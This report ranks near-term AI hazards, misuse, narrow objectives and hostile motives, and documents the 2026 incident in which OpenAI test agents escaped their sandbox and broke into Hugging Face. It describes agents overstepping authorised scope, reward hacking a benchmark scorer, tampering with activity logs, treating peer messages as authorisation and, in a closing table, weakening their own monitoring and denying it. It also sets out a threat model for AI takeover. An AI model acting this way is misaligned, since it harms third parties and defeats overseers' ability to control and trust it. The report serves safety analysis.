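# Ranking near-term AI hazards: misuse, narrow objectives with weakened safeguards, and hostile machine motives

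## Three hazards and what it takes to rank them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm within the next few years, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about which danger to put first. Much of the disagreement is about three hazards. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The second is a system that pursues a narrow objective, such as passing a test, and disregards limits that its operators took for granted. Such a system can do more damage if someone has weakened its safeguards. The third, familiar from films, is a system with a hostile motive, meaning its own aim to harm people.

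In late July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had hacked outside organisations, the best known of which was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported similar behaviour in its own tests. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) reported that people online compared the models to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. The comparison raises the question of whether the models had hostile motives.

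Some of the analysts in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (11 August 2026) noted that the testers had removed safeguards on purpose to find the limits of the technology, and that in each incident the system was working towards an objective humans had assigned. Arun Sundararajan, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, called the hacks "cause for concern, but not in a science fiction-y way". Jason Hausenloy, a policy lead at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was more alarmed. He told ABC News that nobody knows how to make such strong models safe, and asked how a rural hospital or an energy grid could defend itself if a firm as well secured as Hugging Face could not.

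These views are compatible because the analysts were discussing the source of the harm, while Hausenloy was discussing how much harm a capable system could do to a weaker target. Ranking hazards requires considering both, after defining some terms.

### Agents and their safeguards

The systems in these incidents were agents. An agent works through a task over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. People already use agents to book travel, read email and schedule appointments, giving them the internet access and personal information they need.

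Developers put several layers of protection around a model. Refusal is the model's tendency to decline harmful requests, which developers instil in the later stages of training. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Fortune (2025) described two that OpenAI had released, which check a user's prompt and the model's answer against a set of rules. Developers can also monitor a system's activity and step in when it looks wrong. Testers add a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system under test away from outside networks. These layers are independent, so "the safeguards were off" can describe very different situations.

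Testers may deliberately reduce a model's protections, because they cannot measure how well it hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI (2026) ran its July evaluation on models with reduced refusals for cyber tasks and without the classifiers used on its public products. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute also had the developers' classifiers switched off and chose to leave the internet connection open. The public cannot buy models in that configuration, so an incident during such a test is better evidence of what a model can do than of what the version sold to customers will do.

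A user may also get past active safeguards, usually by jailbreaking. This means writing prompts designed to evade the safeguards and extract, for example, instructions for building a weapon.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Nobody can make that person run a classifier, either. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat this as a reason why open release can expose the world to more harm than access through a company's own servers.

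Finally, a protection may not be running, because someone misconfigured it or never built it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. AISI had not built live monitoring for its evaluation, and its security team noticed the trouble afterward from general network traffic.

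The analysts' first point is therefore only partly right. Anthropic had left out its classifiers and monitoring on purpose, but the models kept their safety training and the open connection was an accident. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a case from the same weeks that happened outside testing, in which an Australian man asked his assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class and it removed a stranger from the list. The fact that testers removed safeguards deliberately also offers limited reassurance, because a criminal with a good jailbreak or a stripped open-weight model can end up with something close to their configuration and no intention of stopping when things go wrong.

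### Who supplied the harmful aim

Two questions sort the cases: who supplied the harmful aim, and what state were the safeguards in?

A case is misuse if a person supplied the harmful aim. It belongs under narrow objectives if nobody did and the harm was a means to some limited goal or a side effect of pursuing it. The motive is hostile only if the system had its own aim of harming people. The state of the safeguards does not change which hazard a case belongs to, but it does change what we can learn from the case. If an agent breaks into a hospital with every protection in place, both its training and the safeguards around it have failed. If testers had switched off half the protections, the most urgent repair may be a better sandbox.

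A widely used scheme from Google DeepMind also starts from intent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". They count something as misuse only if the user is acting against the developer's wishes, so a government that built a system to attack its neighbours would fall outside their definition. This report counts that case as misuse because the harmful aim is still human.

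Misalignment is harder to define. A misaligned system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues require that the system cause the harm "knowingly", but they use that term broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training and not in circumstances hidden from it. If a model tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody had mentioned the funeral to it, that is a mistake and not misalignment. The same is true if an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs repair. Such mistakes fall outside the three hazards, as do harms that arise from interactions among many people, firms and systems with no single one at fault.

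Misalignment, as defined here, covers both narrow objectives and hostile motives. The gym assistant was misaligned, and Skynet would be too. Shah and colleagues sum up the driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", which fits hostile motives far better than narrow objectives. Someone who ranks "misalignment" above misuse could have either hazard in mind, so it helps to ask which.

Narrow objectives and hostile motives differ in whether harm is a step toward the goal or the goal itself. The mildest form of the narrow objective is reward hacking, where a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. More capable agents also pick up instrumental goals, such as getting passwords, money or network access, because these help them achieve something else. Hurting a third party can be one of those steps. A rough test is whether the agent would still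 have done the harm if it could have reached its assigned goal just as easily without hurting anyone. If so, the motive begins to look hostile.

Nothing disclosed about the summer's incidents points to hostile machine motives. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the runs it described. But the models did more than follow orders. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents improvised these actions in pursuit of an objective that people had chosen.

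### Two hard cases

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to raise 50,000 dollars by Friday and says nothing about how. The agent finds a hospital with an outdated server, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. This is a narrow-objective case, because the owner had no thought of hospitals and the agent attacked one only to get the money, although to the hospital it looks exactly like organised crime.

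If the owner kept the order vague so that he could deny everything later, he supplied the harmful aim and the case is misuse. Another owner might fall between these two, suspecting what might happen but not caring much. "Deliberately" does not cover carelessness, so his case stays under narrow objectives, whatever a court might decide about his liability. The same server logs fit all three owners, so an investigator may never learn which one gave the order, and any count of incidents by hazard is uncertain as a result.

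Suppose a criminal sends out an agent to extort money from one company and then loses track of it. The agent copies itself to other machines and attacks firms he has never heard of. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The runaway agent fits this definition, which doesn't specify who intended the harm. The case is also misuse by origin, because a human supplied the aim, and the attacks on the other firms are misaligned, because even he did not intend them. Tallying the case once under misuse and again under loss of control would count one incident twice.

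Mixed cases may soon be common. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of offensive agents on purpose, according to Axios. Shah and colleagues imagine the reverse, a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The three hazards are still useful for asking where a harm began, but not every case will fit neatly into one of them.

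### What a ranking needs

A hazard is a potential source of harm, whereas a risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, according to the international standard quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The same paper cites an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, from 1981, which describes a risk by its scenario, likelihood and consequences. Public debate tends to skip the scenario. Yet misuse ranges from a forged invoice to an engineered epidemic, and narrow objectives could lead to anything from a lost place in a gym class to, conceivably, a dead power grid, so nobody can rank these hazards without specifying which scenarios they are comparing.

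The scenario needs a time horizon. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows how much the risk depends on it. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a tiny chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year can be large. If each of n independent interactions has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful interaction is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented p of one in ten million and a hundred million interactions a year, this probability is more than 99.99 per cent. The horizon also affects which hazards are candidates, since a two-year horizon favours harms already under way, while a twenty-year ranking must include systems that nobody has built yet.

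Ranking the hazards also depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's threshold of thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, and criticises the company for attaching no probabilities to it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. These thresholds do not all measure the same thing, but the highest number of people is about sixteen million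 times the lowest. Two experts can therefore agree on the facts and still name different hazards as "the most likely to be catastrophic".

For probability and severity together, the standard tool is expected harm. Anterola and colleagues compute it for each route by which an attacker might do damage:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when it does. The harm that AI adds through each route is the harm with AI minus the harm that the same route would have produced without it, and the total is the sum of these differences. The related term uplift means how much more harm a person can do with AI than with the tools already available.

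The subtraction is hard, partly because the baseline is uncertain. For cybercrime, the paper starts from an estimate of 500 billion dollars in yearly damage worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to a trillion. If AI increased that damage by a tenth, the increase could be anywhere from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars. The result also depends on which baseline is chosen. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, a second dangerous model adds little once the first is on the market, even if the two together add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI.

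Measuring damage against a baseline without AI also affects the hazards unequally. Fraud and hacking were common long before AI, so much of the damage done with its help would have happened anyway and isn't counted. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has no close counterpart in that baseline, so nearly all of its damage is counted.

The formula is biased in the opposite direction, because it needs a number of attempts, N, and so assumes attackers who can be counted. Anterola and colleagues apply it to misuse. Even there, they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to give a usable figure, and for AI that automates AI research they gave up on modelling harm and tracked the speed of progress instead. For a hostile motive, there is no record of attempts from which to estimate N. Anyone who trusts only firm numbers will tend to rank cybercrime first, partly because it is the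 easiest to count.

Company safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk that results, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes. When there are few or no past cases, forecasters may have to rely on expert judgement. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the limits of this method for advanced AI remain little studied. A cautious analyst can deliberately overestimate a risk by using the upper end of the plausible range for its probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes this approach for the risk that a system leads a user to self-harm. The approach is sensible for a single product, but when several hazards are compared, it moves whichever one people understand least up the ranking.

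Expected harm also doesn't account for whether anyone can undo the damage. A hospital can restore its files from a backup. Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophes that humanity eventually recovers from and existential ones, after which it never regains its full potential and nobody can apply what was learned. Some researchers therefore want to make preventing improbable, extreme outcomes a priority alongside work on present harms. Others dispute how much attention such outcomes should get, and more data on today's incidents will not settle that disagreement.

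Finally, ranking the hazards requires estimating how much extra effort would help. The largest risk may be a poor use of the next million dollars if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if reducing it makes another risk worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. They do not think this conflict is inevitable, and they recommend measures such as better governance and AI control, which aims to limit the damage even a misaligned system can do.

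### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Each year, 2,000 small AI-assisted attacks hit hospitals and other services, and each causes one death on average. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a single catastrophe that would kill five million people. Without AI, 1,800 of the 2,000 deaths from small attacks would still have happened, but the catastrophe could not have. A fixed extra budget would either stop one small attack in twenty or cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth.

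| Measure | Small attacks | Rare catastrophe | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 500 | Small attacks |
| Chance per year of a million deaths | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | Catastrophe |
| Expected deaths per year that AI adds | 200 | 500 | Catastrophe |
| Expected deaths per year that the extra budget prevents | 100 | 50 | Small attacks |

The hazards' ranking changes twice down the table, although the imagined world stays the same. A hospital administrator and an official who plans for pandemics could each defend a different row.

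The "practically zero" estimate depends on the small attacks being independent. Copies of one AI model share flaws, so the small attacks could add up to something much larger if a single flaw let attackers into thousands of hospitals in the same week. The first row is also fragile, because the catastrophe causes more expected deaths than the small attacks if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 2,500. For an event that has never happened, it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 1 in 2,500 from 1 in 10,000.

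## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack the company. The incident is the best-documented case of reward hacking doing real damage to an outsider.

Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts of the attack. OpenAI also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, read the agents' recorded reasoning. The researchers reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The accounts agree on most of what happened and differ somewhat on why it happened.

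### The test and the models

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given a piece of software and told of a weakness in it, then has to break in through that weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced refusals and without classifiers. It meant each agent to work alone, in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but all the agents could install software through a shared internal service.

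Most of the attackers (about 95 per cent, according to Wijk and colleagues) were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on public sale. The split doesn't show which model was more likely to join the attack, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched from each.

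Agents could not pass some tasks by following the rules. The instructions said that only a break-in through the named weakness would count, but sometimes that weakness did not allow one. The benchmark's creators thought this mistake might affect 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI had given some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### From a note to a break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, during training unrelated to hacking. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left a note in the shared software service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

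A security alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using the service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the service out, and an investigation found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company thought it had fixed the problem, and it resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered.

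The message board was back within two days. Late on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and within hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some became coordinators. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Meanwhile agents had regained access to the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws.

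On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds more stopped what they were doing and joined. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's internal messaging and copied some private evaluation data into public datasets.

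Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The attack caused real but limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Nothing in the accounts approaches the legal thresholds for catastrophe described earlier, although the same access to a hospital's network could have caused much greater harm.

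### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sifts its security alerts. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. By then it knew that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the campaign, but not who ran it. It guessed that the agents used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and so took the incident for misuse. Nothing in the more than 17,000 recorded events it had to work from showed that the agents were trying to pass a test.

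OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then its agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they later gained administrator access to a research cluster. That activity set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

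Some readers distrusted the announcement. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also pointed out that the law depends on whether someone knowingly hacks a website, so it is unclear who, if anyone, committed a crime. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that industry figures pressed OpenAI within days to explain how the models had rationalised what they did.

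Two OpenAI staff members revealed the message board and the earlier internal breach at the Black Hat security conference in early August (SC Media, 2026). OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation both appeared on 26 August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the named weakness, but without the full wording, outsiders can't judge how plainly OpenAI told the agents to leave other systems alone.

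### What the agents wanted

In July OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions and were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Press accounts repeated this; Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for instance, described a group of models stealing the answers to a benchmark.

The outside investigators found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any agent that had cheated. So they set out to trick it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

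To measure this, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI system label the reason or reasons in each agent's recorded reasoning.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
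| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system picked a single main reason for each agent, it labelled about 60 per cent as seeking the scorer and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or past attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely. They also think the two motives often overlap, since an agent might want records of past attempts to learn about the scorer. The first explanation was therefore more incomplete than false, and OpenAI has not entirely dropped it. In its technical report, OpenAI still describes agents looking for solutions online, though it concedes in a blog post from the same day that most of them already had the correct flag.

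The correction matters for prevention. If the agents had only wanted an answer key, locking it up would have removed their reason to attack. But they had the key and kept going for days because of a check that did not exist. The attack gained them nothing, since OpenAI's version of the scorer looked only at the flag and would have given their cheated answers full marks.

Impossible tasks drove the whole effort. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent inside a sandbox would find it difficult to tell the difference. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

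### Malice, indifference and loyalty

Many of the agents identified their actions as out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra", one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to go on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

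A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged the activity malicious, and OpenAI quotes another: "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." (RCE, remote code execution, means running one's own commands on someone else's machine.) Others took part but ruled out certain actions. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, though it continued the intrusion. When another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

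None of this looks like malice. The agents' reported reasoning shows no wish to see Hugging Face suffer, and their interest in it depended on how useful it was. The most prolific coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards. A harmless route to a perfect score was open the whole time, but the agents didn't know about it, so the rough test for a hostile motive also suggests there was none.

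The test is less clear-cut for agents with no clear plan. Wijk and colleagues found that many only vaguely hoped to find something interesting to share, and two thirds of the sample wanted access or credentials for general use. These instrumental goals were no longer tied to any particular task. An agent that collects access because it is usually useful is still not trying to hurt anyone, but it may not stop when its task is done.

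The agents are better described as indifferent. They could name the ethical problem, but it rarely changed what they did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Agents also tampered with some records of their own activity, mainly to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that any of them wanted to deceive people.

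But the agents cooperated with each other. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and the investigators noticed no free riding. Some experiments could succeed only if an agent put its own task at risk, and agents recruited volunteers for these, sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. One agent with a very large budget left persuaded itself to volunteer: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

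That remark also shows that some agents thought they were sacrificing little, because they had already seen a cheated flag and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Another agent, which had invented one of the risky experiments, cancelled its own attempt after deciding that the risk to its task was too great. The agents' loyalty also doesn't require any feeling. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate on shared tasks through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to a setting where it hadn't provided one.

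The loyalty, whatever its origin, weakened what restraint the agents had. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The agents were relying on each other to judge right and wrong, although they all had the same problem.

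### How far the evidence on motive can be trusted

Almost everything known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text might not reveal everything that drives a model, but there is some reason to take it seriously here, because the agents put great effort into misleading the scorer about their actions and seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning.

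A bigger worry is that the three investigators gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the attackers look better than they were. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them.

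The general picture is more reliable than the percentages. It does not depend on any one label or summary, since the researchers read key passages themselves and could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

The sample also limits what anyone can conclude about AI agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them used the message board, which is at most 6 per cent if the total was at least 20,000. The transcripts came almost entirely from that group, so the finding that over 90 per cent joined the attack describes agents that had already found a forbidden channel and chosen to use it. It is unknown how the others would have behaved if they had found the board.

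OpenAI set the boundaries of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations of agents' reasoning, so much of the published reasoning is paraphrased. The researchers say that every important removal is marked.

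METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, which the team valued at about 400,000 dollars. Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Did the missing safeguards cause it?

OpenAI's own account gives some support to the idea that the attack happened because testers had removed the safeguards. But several protections were missing, and the evidence differs for each.

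The role of refusals is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had reduced them for cyber tasks, but Wijk and colleagues report that neither model was "helpful-only", the industry's term for a model without the usual training to refuse. This is consistent with the scruples the agents showed and with the few that stopped taking part. The agents needed to be willing to hack the assigned program and unwilling to hack anything else, and a general reluctance about cyberattacks is a crude way to achieve this. OpenAI does not report a rerun with full refusals and everything else unchanged.

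OpenAI did run a related test after the incident, measuring how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The models in the original test had only light, generic instructions. When OpenAI added the system prompt (standing instructions) from one of its public products and the software that normally runs the model, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and "could" may mean the best case, but they suggest that plain instructions about staying within bounds help a lot. Even a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

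The classifiers would almost certainly have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but they would have done so whether or not an agent was cheating, so they would have prevented the test as well. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. OpenAI's auto-review system is more selective, using a second model to check risky actions before they go ahead. In early trials on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

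There is a stronger case for blaming the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it has the benefit of hindsight, having improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Staff had also seen unauthorised activity in late May and again on 27 June, when they let the test continue. They saw it a third time on 5 July, and OpenAI restarted testing two days later. More alerts would have helped only if OpenAI had also changed how staff responded to them. The company now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

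OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had been rewarding the wrong behaviour, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high score. Another agent was told to publish a post with a particular time stamp, which its tools did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. In a training run that contributed to the main attacking model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more frequent.

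This evidence is correlational, since OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without those rewards to see whether it behaves better, but the timing makes it persuasive. The first message board and the first unauthorised internet access came in May, prompted by tasks involving spreadsheets and protein files. That behaviour did not require anyone to weaken the model's refusals to hack. The missing safeguards explain why the agents faced so few barriers in July, but by then OpenAI's training had already taught them to look for ways around obstacles.

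### Containment failure or warning

The incident can be read as a failure of containment, in which OpenAI put strong hacking models, some with impossible tasks, into a poorly isolated sandbox and did not watch them closely. OpenAI's technical report leans towards this reading when it calls the episode an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The remedies would mostly be standard computer security measures, such as stricter isolation, independent layers of defence and faster shutdown. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) drew a similar lesson for every company that uses agents.

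Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, was far more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she said she had expected to find a handful of agents that had stolen an answer key. Her starting point for comparison was the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass. From there, she wrote, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

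In the route Cotra has in mind, agents would set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers and disable the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw newer and more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control over how the next models were built, and by then governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. Writing in late August, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of setting up the hidden operation within about six months. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she fears that later ones will try to hide and that the next warning may be harder to see.

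Her "50 per cent" is an impression of distance, not a measurement, and the later steps require things that nobody observed in July. The agents had no lasting aim beyond their tests, and they often got in one another's way. But the containment reading is also incomplete. It explains how the agents got out but barely explains why so many kept going after recognising that they should stop. A better sandbox would leave that inclination in place when a customer gives a similar model access to real systems.

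An event at the end of the incident counts in favour of Cotra's view. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' work was still useful to another model after they had stopped running, and none of the agents needed to plan for that.

OpenAI has used both readings. In its blog post, it called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause a real loss of control. It paused some training of its newest models and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run.

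## Other AI agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened in a test with several protections missing, so it doesn't show whether the danger disappears when safeguards are on. Other disclosures from 2026 help answer that question, although most also come from tests or training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, pointed out that the hacks at the three companies all occurred in internal evaluations rather than in work for customers. But OpenAI has also described problems when its own staff used a model, and some customers have reported losing data.

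The table lists the main cases. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, similar to ExploitGym. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, ran several of them.

| Case and setting | Assigned task | Internet access | Safeguards off or missing | What the agents did | Damage | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular (tests, from April) | Capture the flag | Open by mistake | Classifiers, live monitoring | Broke into three organisations | Stolen credentials, exposed company data | Anthropic, 24 July |
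| OpenAI's models at Irregular (test) | Capture the flag | Open by mistake | Reduced safeguards | Broke into a real website | Limited to that site's data, as far as Irregular knows | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular (test) | Cybersecurity test | Open by mistake | Unclear | Broke into a company and changed its systems | Unclear | Unclear; Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
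| Mythos 5 at AISI (test, July) | Capture the flag | Open on purpose | Classifiers, live monitoring | Used false identities to push malicious code | No real-world harm found | AISI, 28 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI (test, July) | Capture the flag | Open on purpose | Classifiers, live monitoring | Used outside accounts and put attack code online | No real-world harm found | AISI, 28 July |
| Medicare portal (training or evaluation, 18 June) | Health research | Open | Monitoring able to stop it at once | Ran its own instructions on a government server | Non-public files opened | OpenAI, mid-August |
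| OpenAI's 19 published cases (mostly training and tests) | Varied | Varied | Monitoring incomplete | Bypassed access limits, invented data, hid mistakes | Varied | Mostly OpenAI, often months later |
| OpenAI's long-running model (internal use) | Research and problem-solving | Restricted by a sandbox | None known; monitoring was on | Got around the sandbox and posted results publicly | None known | OpenAI, by July |
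| Weakened monitoring (OpenAI, October report) | Routine instructions | Unclear | The agents weakened the monitoring themselves | One also denied having done so | Unclear | OpenAI, which described it on 20 October |

### One testing company's mistake

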